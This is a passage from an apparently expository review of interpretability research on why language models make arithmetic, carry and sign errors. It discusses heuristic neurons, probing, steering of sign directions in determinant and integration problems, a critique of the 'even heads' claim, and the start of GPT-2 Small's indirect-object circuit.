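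In the later feed-forward layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for a high score. The most important neurons differ between operations, so the researchers treated each operation as having its own circuit of 3,200 neurons. If these neurons write the answer and the attention heads only supply the numbers, strengthening heads repairs arithmetic only indirectly, which would fit RASteer's small gains in Llama-3-8B.

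### Rules about ranges, remainders and digits

Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers and looked for patterns. They found five kinds of rule:

- **Range:** the neuron responds when a number or the result lies in an interval. L24N12439 is most active in subtractions with results between 150 and 180.
- **Remainder:** it responds to numbers that leave a particular remainder. L29N1647 responds when the result of a subtraction is divisible by 8, and the tokens it promotes most include "192", "384" and "288".
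- **Digit pattern:** it responds to particular digits in particular places, such as a 6 in the tens place of the result.
- **Identical numbers:** it responds when both numbers are the same. In subtraction, L30N8806 does this and promotes "0".
- **Several results:** in division, some neurons promote a small set of unrelated answers.

Neurons that respond to the result usually promote matching answers directly. Those that respond to only one of the two numbers often promote no sensible answer and seem to prepare information for later layers.

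An automated test assigned at least one rule to 91% of the important neurons. It compared the problems that a rule covers with an equal number of problems on which the neuron was strongest, and accepted the rule if the two sets shared at least 60% of their problems. This threshold is loose, since up to 40% of a neuron's strongest responses can break its rule. The test also had many rules to choose from, including 83 remainder rules for each number and another 83 for the result. The labels therefore describe what a neuron mostly does, and a neuron labelled "even first number" may not respond to some even numbers.

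Two ablation experiments tested whether the rules matter. In one, the researchers switched off all the neurons with a given rule. Accuracy on problems that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and fell less on problems that did not fit it. In the other, for each problem, they switched off neurons whose rules applied to it. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons with other rules. The researchers could therefore use a problem's numbers alone to predict which neurons it depends on.

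They also checked whether the rules had replaced a general method during training. In Pythia-6.9B, the rules developed gradually between training steps 23,000 and 143,000. At every stage they tested, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. This is good evidence that the model always depended on these neurons, but it doesn't rule out a general method that used the same neurons to write its result, since switching them off would disable that method too.

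### How a near miss wins

Suppose only two rules apply to 226 − 68, which equals 158. One neuron responds to results in the 150s, and another to results that end in 8. The following invented numbers are the neurons' direct contributions to four candidate answers.

| | 148 | 155 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range rule | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Last-digit rule | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Sum | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
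| Sum with the last-digit rule at one fifth of its strength | 1.4 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Sum without the range rule | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Neither rule alone identifies 158, but together they put it 1.5 logits ahead. If the last-digit neuron responds only weakly to this pair of numbers, 155 leads by 0.1 logits. If the range neuron doesn't respond at all, 148, 158 and 168 tie, and any small influence can decide between them. The size of an error would therefore be a clue to its cause. A weak last-digit rule should produce answers that are off by a few units, while a weak range rule should produce answers that are off by a multiple of ten.

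The range neuron supports 155 more than 158 because a neuron's scores for the tokens are fixed. Real range neurons also favour some numbers in their interval over others. For example, L31N9208 responds to sums between about 240 and 270, and promotes the token "254" most. It helps whenever the answer is in that interval, but ranks the answer first only when it is 254.

This makes it hard to apply Rai and colleagues' definition of a sound mechanism to arithmetic. As with parentheses, a neuron can rank at most two answers first. With a thousand possible answers, nearly every neuron would count as faulty, including those the model needs to answer correctly.

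### What differs when the model is wrong

Nikankin and colleagues proposed two reasons for errors. Too few neurons might have rules that apply to a problem, or those neurons might respond too weakly or give the right answer too little support. The team compared 50 problems that Llama-3-8B had solved with 50 that it had not.

The unsolved problems had more applicable neurons on average than the solved ones, which is evidence against the first reason. But the neurons' total contribution to the right answer's logit was slightly lower. The researchers conclude that errors come mainly from weak support for the right answer, not from a lack of rules.

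The difference was small and may partly reflect the mix of operations. Since the model makes more mistakes in multiplication than in addition, a random sample of its errors would contain more multiplications than a random sample of its successes. The contributions would then differ between the samples even if every rule worked equally well in both.

A more serious limitation is that the comparison covers only the right answer's logit. Whether the model outputs 158 also depends on how much support 155 receives. If the right answer had almost the same support in both samples, the errors might come mostly from stronger support for a wrong answer, as Rai and colleagues' account would predict.

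### Rough estimates, exact digits and number circles

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar combination of partial results in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger commercial model made by Anthropic. Anthropic's researchers built a "replacement model", which imitates the original's feed-forward layers with 30 million simpler units called features. They traced how these features influence one another, then tested the results by changing activations in the original model. For addition, they found two parallel paths, one coarse and one fine-grained.

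Two such paths can be enough for an exact answer. For 47 + 38, an estimate of "between 81 and 89" and a last digit of 5 leave only 85. If the estimate widens to "between 74 and 96", 75 and 95 also fit. A range rule combined with a last-digit rule has the same structure and can fail in the same way. However, Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they warn that even the successful cases capture a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

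Other researchers think models do have a general method. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by a "Clock" algorithm, which combines the helices of the two numbers into the helix of their sum. On a circle that represents last digits, for example, each unit is a turn of 36 degrees. Turning by six units and then by eight gives 504 degrees, which is one full turn plus 144 degrees, the position of 4. The algorithm works for any pair of digits, so it needs no separate rule for 6 + 8.

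Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes an addition module that works on several such circles in parallel, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and combines the results. This may differ less from a collection of heuristics than it seems. A neuron that responds to results ending in 8 could be one of many that read the position on the last-digit circle, and the heuristics would then be the output stage of a general method. Nikankin and colleagues instead regard such periodic features as only part of a wider set of heuristics.

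A general method can also produce near misses, so they don't show that rules are missing. On a circle with a period of 100, neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a slight inaccuracy could turn 58 into 57. Errors would be better evidence of missing rules if they clustered on a class of problems that a particular partial rule cannot handle.

### Carries that the model has to anticipate

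Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) identified such a class in *The Lookahead Limitation*. People usually add from right to left so that they know each carry before they need it, but a language model writes the leftmost digit first. In 147 + 255 = 402, the first digit depends on a carry that starts in the units column and passes through the tens column.

The researchers propose that models look ahead by only one digit. To write the hundreds digit, a model would add the tens digits and infer whether they produce a carry:

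- If they add up to 8 or less, there is no carry, whatever the units are.
- If they add up to 10 or more, there is a carry.
- If they add up to exactly 9, the answer depends on the units, and the model has to guess.

They tested Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write one digit per token, on 100 sums of each kind. The table gives their accuracy on the hundreds digit.

| Tens digits | Example | Mistral | Gemma |
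|---|---|---|---|
| Below 9, no carry from the units | 231 + 124 | 100% | 100% |
| Below 9, carry from the units | 236 + 125 | 100% | 99% |
| Above 9 | 252 + 163 | 100% | 99% |
| Exactly 9, carry from the units | 246 + 155 | 77% | 81% |
| Exactly 9, no carry from the units | 256 + 142 | 71% | 86% |

Nearly all the errors occur where the one-digit rule gives no answer, which is strong evidence of a systematic gap. But on an equal mix of the last two kinds, Mistral averages 74% and Gemma 83.5%, while guessing would average 50% even with a constant bias for or against a carry. Both models must therefore use some information about the units.

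The paper overestimates the accuracy of its proposed heuristic. It predicts 97.4% for the hundreds digit, close to the measured accuracy, by treating the 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. But 9 is the most common sum and occurs for a tenth of digit pairs, so the heuristic would reach only about 95%. Gemma scored 97.1% without a solved example in the prompt and 98.0% with one, and Mistral scored 94.6% and 97.5%. Three of these four scores are higher than the heuristic would reach. A weak rule for the second digit ahead would explain the results better than no rule.

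The researchers also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a model's activations. While the models were writing the hundreds digit, the probes could recover the units digit less than 24% of the time. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the models ignore the units digit. But guessing would be right about 10% of the time, so the activations may still contain weak information about it.

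The gap grows when there are more numbers to add, because a column can receive a larger carry. With four numbers, the carry from the units can be anything from 0 to 3, so a tens column that adds up to 27, 28 or 29 could carry either 2 or 3 into the hundreds. As expected from the heuristic, accuracy on the first digit fell as the sums included more numbers. With eight or more, the models did somewhat worse than expected, possibly because such long sums are rare in training.

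Llama-3-8B avoids the problem in three-digit sums by writing all three digits as one token, and it made no errors on the two difficult kinds. On six-digit sums, which it has to write as two tokens, its accuracy dropped sharply on the last digit of the first token when a carry had to pass through a column that added up to 9. The model can evidently handle such carries within a token, so its difficulty seems to be using digits that belong to a later token.

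### The same calculation in symbols, words and code

Whether a model solves a problem can also depend on how the problem is written. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested three Llama models on the same calculations written as symbols, Python code and word problems. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, got 21% of multiplications right in symbols and 73% in code. Llama-3-8B got 75% right in symbols, 97% in code and 65% in word problems.

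The researchers identified the important neurons separately for each format. These sets overlapped most among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Keeping only the shared neurons in the later feed-forward layers preserved most of the right answer's relative logit, and removing them sharply reduced it.

They then took pairs of numbers that Llama-3-8B handled correctly in one format but not in another. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one, at the last position only. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

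The researchers conclude that the errors come from different activations of a shared circuit rather than from separate circuits. The necessary rules can't be missing for these problems, because the same neurons produce the right answer when the same numbers appear in another format. The experiment doesn't establish why the neurons' activations were wrong in the failed run. Activations at the last position already reflect the answer, so copying them from the successful run largely copies its result. The original fault could be earlier, for instance in how the model extracts the numbers from a word problem.

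The choice of problems also limits the conclusion. The transfer experiment excludes problems that the model fails in every format, so it leaves out errors caused by a rule that is missing in every format. The shared neurons don't always have the same function, either. On average, only 30.6% were assigned exactly the same kinds of rule in all three formats, though the sets of rules overlapped considerably more than chance would predict.

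### Correct answers that a probe can read

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, present evidence that a model's activations may contain the right answer even when it writes a wrong one. They studied three-digit addition in Gemma 2 2B, an instruction-tuned model that writes one digit per token. Because the model gets about 99% of these sums right, they assembled a set of 800 sums balanced between right and wrong answers. They trained probes on the residual stream at the equals sign, just before the model writes its answer.

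In the last few layers, the probes identified the hundreds digit the model was about to write roughly 92% of the time. Other probes identified the correct hundreds digit more than 90% of the time, even though the model got about half of the sums wrong. By comparing two such probes, or by training one directly to detect errors, the researchers could tell with more than 90% accuracy whether the model's digit was right.

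The probes might have been adding the two numbers themselves. To check this, Sun and colleagues showed that probes could already read the digits of both numbers at layer 5, with 88% to 100% accuracy, but could read the correct sum only in much later layers. The probes are therefore unlikely to have simply added the raw digits. But later layers may store the numbers in a partly combined form that is easier to add, so a probe could still be completing a calculation that the model had left unfinished. Sun and colleagues favour the cautious interpretation that the probes refine "partial, noisy information about the result".

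The error detectors may also be recognising difficult sums. In a separate count, the model made 3,329 errors in about 320,000 sums, and all but one had a wrong hundreds digit. About two thirds also had a wrong tens digit, but only 16% had a wrong units digit. Missed carries would produce this pattern, because a model that overlooks the carry in 147 + 255 might write 392. Suppose all the errors occur in sums whose tens digits add up to 9. About a tenth of the sums the model gets right are also of this kind. A detector that flagged every such sum would then be right 95% of the time on a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, without using the model's answer. Testing the detectors only on sums of this kind would show whether they can distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

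Even if the correct digit is present, the model may not use it. Suppose that the residual stream is

x = a·u + b·v,

where u and v are perpendicular directions, a encodes the digit that the model will write, and b encodes the correct one. A probe can learn to read b perfectly. But if the output matrix responds only to u, or if v raises the logits of all the digits equally, changing b will never change the answer. The information might be left over from an earlier step, or might arrive in a form that no later component responds to.

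An intervention could settle this. If changing b changes the model's answer accordingly, the model uses that information. Sun and colleagues instead asked the model to redo the steps that a detector had flagged in longer word problems. With their best prompt wording, it corrected 11.8% of the 178 genuine errors. Its failure to correct the rest suggests that the right answer was not readily available to it, but telling a model to recalculate does not test the same thing as changing the relevant activations.

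### Telling missing rules from outvoted ones

As in the worked example with parentheses, a single sum of logits is not enough to tell whether a rule was too weak or was outvoted. We also need to compare the failed problems with similar ones that the model solves. A weak rule gives the right answer less support on the failed problems, while an outvoted rule gives it the usual support but the opposition is stronger.

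| Experiment on failed problems | Rule missing | Rule too weak | Rule outvoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the relevant neurons' support for the right answer over the wrong one | None | Less than on solved problems | As much as on solved problems |
| Measure the other components' support for the wrong answer | Normal | Normal | Unusually strong |
| Strengthen the relevant neurons | No repair | Repair likely | Repair likely |
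| Remove the components that most favour the wrong answer | Often another near miss | Right answer possible | Right answer likely |

Strengthening a rule cannot by itself show whether the rule was weak or was outvoted by other rules, so the measurements in the first two rows matter most. They should compare the right answer with the answer the model gave. Nikankin and colleagues' total covers only the right answer.

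Sums whose tens digits add up to 9 would suit this test. Mistral and Gemma get 71% to 86% of them right, so a researcher could compare many right and wrong answers to sums that pose the same difficulty. If the neurons that respond to the units digits are equally active in both groups, something else must be overriding them. If they are less active when the model gets the sum wrong, the rule itself is too weak.

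## Sign errors: when the same layers write right and wrong answers

In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) found no separate faulty part behind wrong plus and minus signs in worked mathematics. This differs from the explanations so far, in which something goes wrong on the failed input, such as a head overriding the right answer or a rule being too weak. The same few layers contribute most to the sign whether it is right or wrong. One of them pushes towards a minus whichever sign the problem needs, so it helps on some problems and hurts on others. Changing these layers' outputs often reversed the wrong signs in four models but hardly ever did in a fifth.

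### One wrong sign in a determinant

A determinant is a single number calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a 4×4 grid, a common method multiplies each entry in the top row by the determinant of a smaller grid, then combines the four products with alternating signs: plus, minus, plus, minus. One grid in the study has the top row −3, −4, −4, −3, and its determinant is

(−3)(−115) − (−4)(−40) + (−4)(30) − (−3)(6) = 345 − 160 − 120 + 18 = 83.

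Qwen-2.5-72B got the size of all four products right but wrote a minus before the third one, where the pattern requires a plus:

345 − 160 + 120 + 18 = 323.

Everything after the wrong sign follows correctly from it. The error is a single token with one obvious alternative, which makes it as convenient to analyze as a closing parenthesis.

Sign errors made up 270 of the 1,156 failures in LinAlg-Bench, the benchmark the researchers based their determinant problems on. The strongest models are less prone to them, and Gemini-3.1-Pro made none.

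### Cases and predictions

The researchers tested Phi-4 (14 billion parameters), Mistral-Small (24 billion), Gemma-3 (27 billion), Llama-3.3 (70 billion) and Qwen-2.5 (72 billion). Besides determinants, they used integration by parts, a calculus rule that introduces a new minus each time it is applied:

∫ u dv = uv − ∫ v du.

The models attempted 18,145 problems at temperature 0, where a model always picks the highest-scoring token. Language models then sorted the failures, with human review of unclear cases, and kept those whose first wrong value was wrong only in its sign. This left 1,528 sign errors. Adding 1,725 correct solutions, examined at the same kind of sign, brought the total to 3,253 cases.

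They used 1,000 of these cases to choose which layers to study and kept the other 2,253, all from new problems, for testing. Before running each model on its held-out cases, they recorded six predictions and the result each one needed to pass. Of the 29 predictions they scored, 23 passed.

That is good evidence that patterns from the first batch recur on new problems, but the pass marks differed between the models. At least 40% of Mistral's determinant errors had to appear late in the network, compared with at least 80% of Phi-4's. For Phi-4, the researchers also predicted that their interventions would fail.

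Four of the six failed predictions concern Gemma. The paper lists its chosen layers as L58 and L60 in one place and L55 and L58 in another, and explains that the held-out data had pointed to L58 and L60. This makes Gemma's results a weaker test than the others.

For every measurement, the researchers fed a model its own solution up to the sign and looked at its scores for the next token. They tracked the sign lead, the logit of the sign the model had written minus the logit of the other sign. At temperature 0, the written sign should always lead, but in Gemma it led in only 66 of the 126 held-out determinant errors. The researchers compared only the form of each sign with a space before it, so the token they measured may not always be the one the model wrote.

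### When the sign appears

Agarwal and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer to find where the written sign's lead was largest. The lead peaked in the last quarter of the network in 72% to 97% of determinant errors and 70% to 100% of integration-by-parts errors, depending on the model. These figures exclude cases where the final lead was below two logits.

In the 323 example, the minus leads by 4.82 logits before any layer has run, because the vector of the preceding token, a closing bracket, already favours it. The plus then leads through the middle of the network, and the minus retakes the lead for good only about 95% of the way through the network or later.

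Correct signs appear just as late, except in Gemma's determinants. On 48 simple subtractions, four of the five models again settled on the sign in the last quarter every time. Signs normally appear late, so lateness can't explain why some are wrong.

The researchers also argue that an error made earlier and carried forward would be visible in the middle layers. The logit lens can't establish this, because it can miss information in earlier layers. Suppose a model miscounts the terms at layer 30 and turns the wrong count into a minus at layer 75. The lens could show a flat line until layer 75, just as it would if the whole mistake happened there. The experiment shows where a sign gets its score, but the error in tracking the alternating pattern may have occurred much earlier.

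### Stamps, amplifiers and a rescue layer

The researchers calculated the direct contribution of each whole feed-forward layer to see which layers favour the written sign. In most models a few late layers stood out, and they were the same ones for right and wrong signs. The researchers then compared each layer's contribution when the model wrote a minus with its contribution when it wrote a plus. They call a layer a "stamp" if it pushes towards the minus in both cases, and an "amplifier" if it pushes towards whichever sign the model writes.

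Qwen's layer 75 is a stamp. The table shows its average effect on the determinant cases.

| Sign Qwen wrote | Right sign | Cases | Average push towards minus | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minus, correctly | Minus | 159 | 1.72 | Helps |
| Plus, wrongly | Minus | 104 | 0.72 | Helps |
| Minus, wrongly | Plus | 102 | 1.74 | Harms |
| Plus, correctly | Plus | 29 | 1.02 | Harms |

Layer 75 does much the same thing in all four groups. It is label-biased in Chang and colleagues' sense, but its bias favours the right sign in the two groups where a minus is right, which contain 263 of the 394 cases in this sample. Calling it faulty because of the 102 wrong minuses would ignore the 159 correct ones that it supports equally strongly.

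In integration by parts, Qwen wrote a minus sign in all 111 places examined. The minus sign was right in 75 of them and wrong in 36.

Qwen also has a "rescue layer", layer 77, which opposes the stamp and pushes hardest when the model writes a plus. The researchers conclude that Qwen makes errors when nothing opposes its tendency to write a minus. This can explain the 102 wrong minuses in determinants, but not the 104 wrong pluses. If layer 77 pushes towards a plus in those cases too, it contributes to the error. Like the stamp, it would then push towards the right sign on some problems and the wrong sign on others.

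Llama's layer 79 seems to strengthen the sign that earlier layers have chosen, whether it is right or wrong. In determinants, it supports correct plus signs by 3.38 logits and wrong ones by 2.99, and correct minus signs by 2.76 and wrong ones by 1.13.

However, the method is biased towards finding amplifiers. It groups cases by the sign the model wrote, and every layer's contribution helps determine that sign. A layer that made the choice itself, or whose contribution varied at random, would also tend to favour the written sign. The evidence for stamps is stronger because a stamp pushes against the written sign whenever that sign is a plus.

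Stamps and amplifiers also differ less than their names suggest. A layer's published average pushes towards the minus in the two groups combine two parts. Half their sum is a constant push, and half their difference is a push that follows the written sign. The following table applies this split to the determinant cases.

| Layer | Cases | Constant push towards minus | Push towards the written sign |
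|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen L75 | Wrong signs | 1.23 | 0.51 |
| Qwen L75 | Right signs | 1.37 | 0.35 |
| Gemma L58 | Wrong signs | 1.58 | 0.60 |
| Gemma L58 | Right signs | 1.13 | 3.43 |
| Llama L79 | Wrong signs | −0.93 | 2.06 |
| Llama L79 | Right signs | −0.31 | 3.07 |

A stamp is a layer whose constant push is larger than the part that follows the written sign. This explains why the researchers classify Gemma's layer 58 as a stamp on errors and an amplifier on correct answers. Its constant push is similar in both cases, but the part that follows the written sign is much weaker on errors, perhaps because earlier layers give it a less definite signal. If so, layer 58 would be working normally and the fault would lie in those earlier layers.

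The researchers suggest that the preference for a minus comes from mathematical writing, where people write "−67" but rarely "+67". They haven't measured this in training text, but they did compare Qwen before and after instruction tuning. Layer 78, the model's other stamp, already pushed towards the minus before tuning, and tuning strengthened that push by roughly 40% to 60%. Layer 75 became a stamp only after tuning.

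### Removing heads and layers

Li and colleagues corrected many reasoning errors by removing one attention head. Agarwal and colleagues found no head with a comparable effect on signs. In each model, they switched off 5 to 12 candidate heads, one at a time, at the position just before the sign. On held-out errors, no head lowered the wrong sign's lead by more than 0.45 logits, and none reversed a sign. They also give a limit of 0.46 logits for the first batch, which conflicts with their report that one Gemma head lowered the lead by 1.01 there.

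This result is limited because each model has more than a thousand heads and the candidates came only from the last layers. When Li and colleagues removed heads at every position in the text, most of the ones that mattered in Qwen2.5-7B were in the first layer. A head that helps a model keep track of terms could be just as early, and testing only late heads would miss it.

Removing one feed-forward layer's contribution also had little effect on average, except in Llama. The researchers take this as evidence that several layers write the sign redundantly. In Qwen, though, the average change over all errors was only −0.07 logits because two opposite effects nearly cancelled out. Removing layer 78's push lowered the lead of wrong minuses by 1.6 logits on the held-out cases but raised the lead of wrong pluses.

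Removing five layers together had larger effects. In Llama, it reduced the average lead of wrong signs in integration by parts from 14.61 to 7.52 logits but changed only one of the 21 signs. Removing five random layers reduced the lead by 0.29 logits on average. In determinants, the same kind of removal reversed 41 of Llama's 192 signs and 24 of Qwen's 147, compared with about 12 and 2 for random layers.

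### Reversing the push

For the main intervention, the researchers used a direction d along which the two signs differ. They subtracted the output matrix's vector for "+" from its vector for "−", adjusted the result for the final normalisation and scaled it to length one. They then changed the output h of two late feed-forward layers in each model:

h ← h − α(h · d)d.

The number α is the dose. A dose of 1 removes the layer's push along d. A dose of 3 reverses the push and roughly doubles it, so a push of 2 logits towards the minus becomes a push of about 4 towards the plus. The researchers call the procedure minus removal, but their main results use a dose of 3. In Llama's held-out determinant errors, doses of 1, 2 and 3 reversed 14, 32 and 71 of 163 signs, respectively.

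The next table gives the results at a dose of 3, with both batches combined. "Reversed" and "broken" both mean that the other sign took the lead.

| Model | Task | Minuses in failed solutions, reversed | Correct minuses, broken | Correct pluses, broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Determinants | 33 of 84 (39%) | 74 of 126 (59%) | 6 of 62 (10%) |
| Gemma | Integration | 33 of 61 (54%) | 64 of 175 (37%) | 0 of 25 |
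| Mistral | Determinants | 62 of 185 (34%) | 92 of 147 (63%) | 42 of 53 (79%) |
| Mistral | Integration | 69 of 91 (76%) | 86 of 114 (75%) | 79 of 85 (93%) |
| Phi-4 | Determinants | 6 of 173 (3%) | 2 of 176 (1%) | 1 of 23 (4%) |
| Phi-4 | Integration | 4 of 108 (4%) | 0 of 130 | 0 of 66 |
| Llama | Determinants | 42 of 121 (35%) | 131 of 138 (95%) | 0 of 72 |
| Llama | Integration | 21 of 26 (81%) | 24 of 24 (100%) | 0 of 46 |
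| Qwen | Determinants | 11 of 39 (28%) | 66 of 159 (42%) | 0 of 29 |
| Qwen | Integration | 13 of 35 (37%) | 0 of 50 | No cases |

The study's most striking result is that the edit reversed 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in Llama's held-out integration errors. With so few cases, the true rate could be as low as about two thirds. In the first batch, the edit reversed 8 of 12.

Across all ten rows, the edit reversed 294 of 923 minuses in the failed solutions (32%) and broke 539 of 1,239 correct ones (44%), so it would be useless as a general repair. The researchers acknowledge that the direction represents "minus" and doesn't distinguish a wrong minus from a right one. Using it safely would require knowing in advance which signs were wrong.

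Some of the 294 reversals changed a minus sign that was already correct. The researchers classify 9 of Llama's 42 determinant reversals and 12 of Mistral's 131 reversals across both tasks as harmful for this reason. These cases were supposed to have a wrong sign at that point, so the procedure for finding wrong signs must have marked some correct ones.

The controls rule out general disruption, since a random direction of the same strength reversed only one of the 923 signs and made none of the correct answers wrong. But a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to d, so it hardly affects the difference between the two signs' scores. The control therefore doesn't show that d is special beyond its built-in property of setting that difference through the output matrix.

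The effects on pluses fit the two types of layer. In Qwen's determinant errors, the edit turned the stamps' push towards the minus into a push towards the plus, and wrong pluses gained 2.44 logits. In Llama's amplifiers, "subtracting the minus" weakened the plus too, because it reversed their support for it. Wrong pluses lost 8.50 logits on average, and 29 of 68 changed into minuses.

All of these results concern a single token. The researchers tried letting the models continue after the edit, but at high doses the solutions often ended without a usable answer. So they can't say how often reversing a sign leads to the right final answer, for example by Qwen continuing from a corrected third term to the correct answer of 83.

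They also used activation patching in Llama and Qwen, replacing late layers' outputs in failed solutions with averages from correct ones. Once they had matched the two groups by written sign, this corrected almost none of the failures, as one would expect if the late layers perform the same function in both groups.

The patching results don't support the conclusion they draw from the reverse experiments, that an error signal can be copied into correct answers and break them. Copying average outputs from failed solutions broke none of Llama's 177 correct answers and, at Qwen's stamps, none of Qwen's 141. The large number of broken answers they cite comes from Mistral, where they again used the sign-direction edit.

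### Why Phi-4 resists

Wrong signs appear late more consistently in Phi-4 than in any other model, in 97% of determinant errors and all integration errors. But the edit reversed only 5 of 122 held-out minus signs in determinants and 3 of 68 in integration. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that finding where a model writes an error does not show that the error can be changed there.

The researchers give two reasons for Phi-4's resistance. First, its wrong signs have very large leads, with a median of 17.8 logits in determinants and mostly between 28 and 32 in integration. The medians are mostly between 5.5 and 7.5 in Gemma, Llama and Qwen, and between 0.5 and 3 in Mistral. Second, about fifteen layers contribute to the sign, and the two edited layers supply only 19% of the feed-forward layers' support for the sign in determinants.

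Much higher doses worked in some cases. At a dose of 12, editing layer 39 alone reversed 29 of 40 integration errors in the first batch. The direction therefore affects Phi-4's answers too, but the usual dose is too small.

The edit's effect on the lead can be estimated without any intervention. On Phi-4's held-out determinant errors, the two edited layers contribute about 1.67 and 1.16 logits to the written sign. If contributions simply add up, a dose of 3 should lower that sign's lead by three times their sum, or 8.5 logits. The measured drop was 8.0, well short of the average lead of 19.5. For Llama, the estimate is 8.4 logits and the measured drop was 7.2. Llama's leads are much smaller, so many of its signs change.

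This agreement qualifies the researchers' conclusion that the size of the lead and the spread across layers are "measurable only by intervening". An ordinary run provides both the lead and each layer's direct contribution, and in these two models that was enough to predict the average effect of the edit. Depth doesn't predict that effect, but the study uses it to measure localisation. Phi-4 counts as the best-localised model because its signs appear in the last quarter of the network. It would score poorly if localisation meant that a few layers contribute most of the lead.

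The type of layer is not a good predictor of the edit's effect either. The researchers suggest that the edit changes stamps more readily than amplifiers, but Llama, which they call a pure amplifier, changed more often than Qwen, their clearest stamp, on both tasks.

It is less clear how redundant Phi-4's layers are. The researchers replaced the outputs of all fifteen contributing layers with averages, and the lead in determinants fell by only 1.34 logits. Self-repair could explain this, but so could the averages themselves. If they came from similar points in other solutions, most of which had a minus, they would have preserved any constant push towards the minus.

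Other work supports the broader point that knowing where a model holds information does little to predict the effect of changing the model there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* had already reported this for changes to a model's weights. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) tested several ways to predict the effect of changing a model's activations. The response to a weak trial edit was by far the best predictor of the effect of stronger edits, and knowing the information's location added little. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) found that a direction can promote a concept in one context and have little effect in another, and that directions found by linear probes often have little influence on the output.

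The direction of a push matters as much as its location. *Vanilla Steering for LLM Arithmetic*, an undated project page, describes a probe that perfectly separated right from wrong five-digit additions in a Qwen2.5 model. Pushing activations along the probe's direction changed at most 9.8% of the answers. Pushing them along the output matrix's vector for the correct digit changed all of them, but this required knowing the answer. The sign direction is the same kind of vector as the one for the correct digit. A strong enough push along it near the end of the network will change almost any sign, so a successful reversal mainly shows that the push was larger than the original sign's lead.

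### Comparing 9.11 with 9.8

Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, also argues that shared components produce both right and wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct output that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8 when the question was formatted with "Q:" and "A:", but answered correctly when the same question simply ended in "Answer:". Copying the output of layer 10's attention from the successful run into the failed one corrected the answer, and copying it the other way produced the error. Sandoval reports that any eight of the layer's sixteen even-numbered heads were enough to correct the answer, that seven never were, and that odd-numbered heads never worked. He concludes that even heads specialise in comparing numbers.

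The evidence for this is very weak. The reported 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials come from repeating one question at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed. Such runs should all give the same result, so they amount to one observation, and the paper's confidence interval of 99.7% to 100% is meaningless. Only two of the five number pairs tested produced the error. The repair worked on 9.8 and 9.11 and failed on 10.9 and 10.11, yet four of the five pairs are listed as successes in the paper's appendix.

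Other numbers in the paper can't be right as stated. A comparison of several models gives error rates such as 95% and 25% from ten runs each, but ten runs can only produce multiples of 10%. The paper also reports testing every combination of even heads and every combination of odd heads 50 times each. That would take about 6.5 million runs, or more than 360 per second over the five hours the whole study reportedly took. One figure shows a 100% success rate for single even heads, while the text says that fewer than eight even heads always fail.

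There is also no obvious reason for training to favour even-numbered heads, since swapping two neighbouring heads in this model, along with their weights, doesn't change the output. An indexing mistake in the code could explain the pattern more easily than different roles for even and odd heads. NYU Tandon, the author's university, repeated the claim in a news item, *Researchers fix Llama-3.1-8B reasoning errors with 8 even attention heads*, and added a "60% accuracy improvement". In the paper, 60% is the share of the attention pattern that had to be replaced for the repair to work.

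No independent replication appears to have been published. A replication would need many different number pairs that the model gets wrong, and sets of eight heads drawn at random from all 32.

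## Heads and layers that oppose the leading answer for a reason

A component that favours the wrong token on one task may still improve the model's predictions overall. Training lowers a model's average loss on general text, and only a tiny part of that text involves choosing signs or closing parentheses. The best-studied examples are two attention heads in GPT-2 Small that work against the right answer in a simple task with names.

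### How GPT-2 Small picks the right name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". The task, called indirect object identification, amounts to choosing the name that appears once over the name that appears twice. Across 100,000 sampled sentences, GPT-2 Small gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time, with an average lead of 3.56.

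The model looks less accurate when the right name has to outscore all other words. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) had GPT-2 Small continue 300 such sentences and counted a continuation as correct only if its first word was the right name. Accuracy was 79.7%, and 42 of the 61 failures came from the 45 sentences in which the object was "the keys". Many of these failures may be reasonable continuations, since "the" can easily follow "gave the keys to". A feature that responds to cryptographic keys was active in almost exactly these sentences, but removing it lowered accuracy on them from 6.7% to 4.4%.

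To find the heads responsible for choosing the name, Wang and colleagues used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one component passes to certain others. They replaced a head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, and measured the effect on the right name's lead. This produced a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 heads, which works in three steps:

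1. At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John" or to the word after it, and record where the name appeared before.
2. "S-inhibition" heads carry this information to the last position, where it makes later heads attend less to "John".
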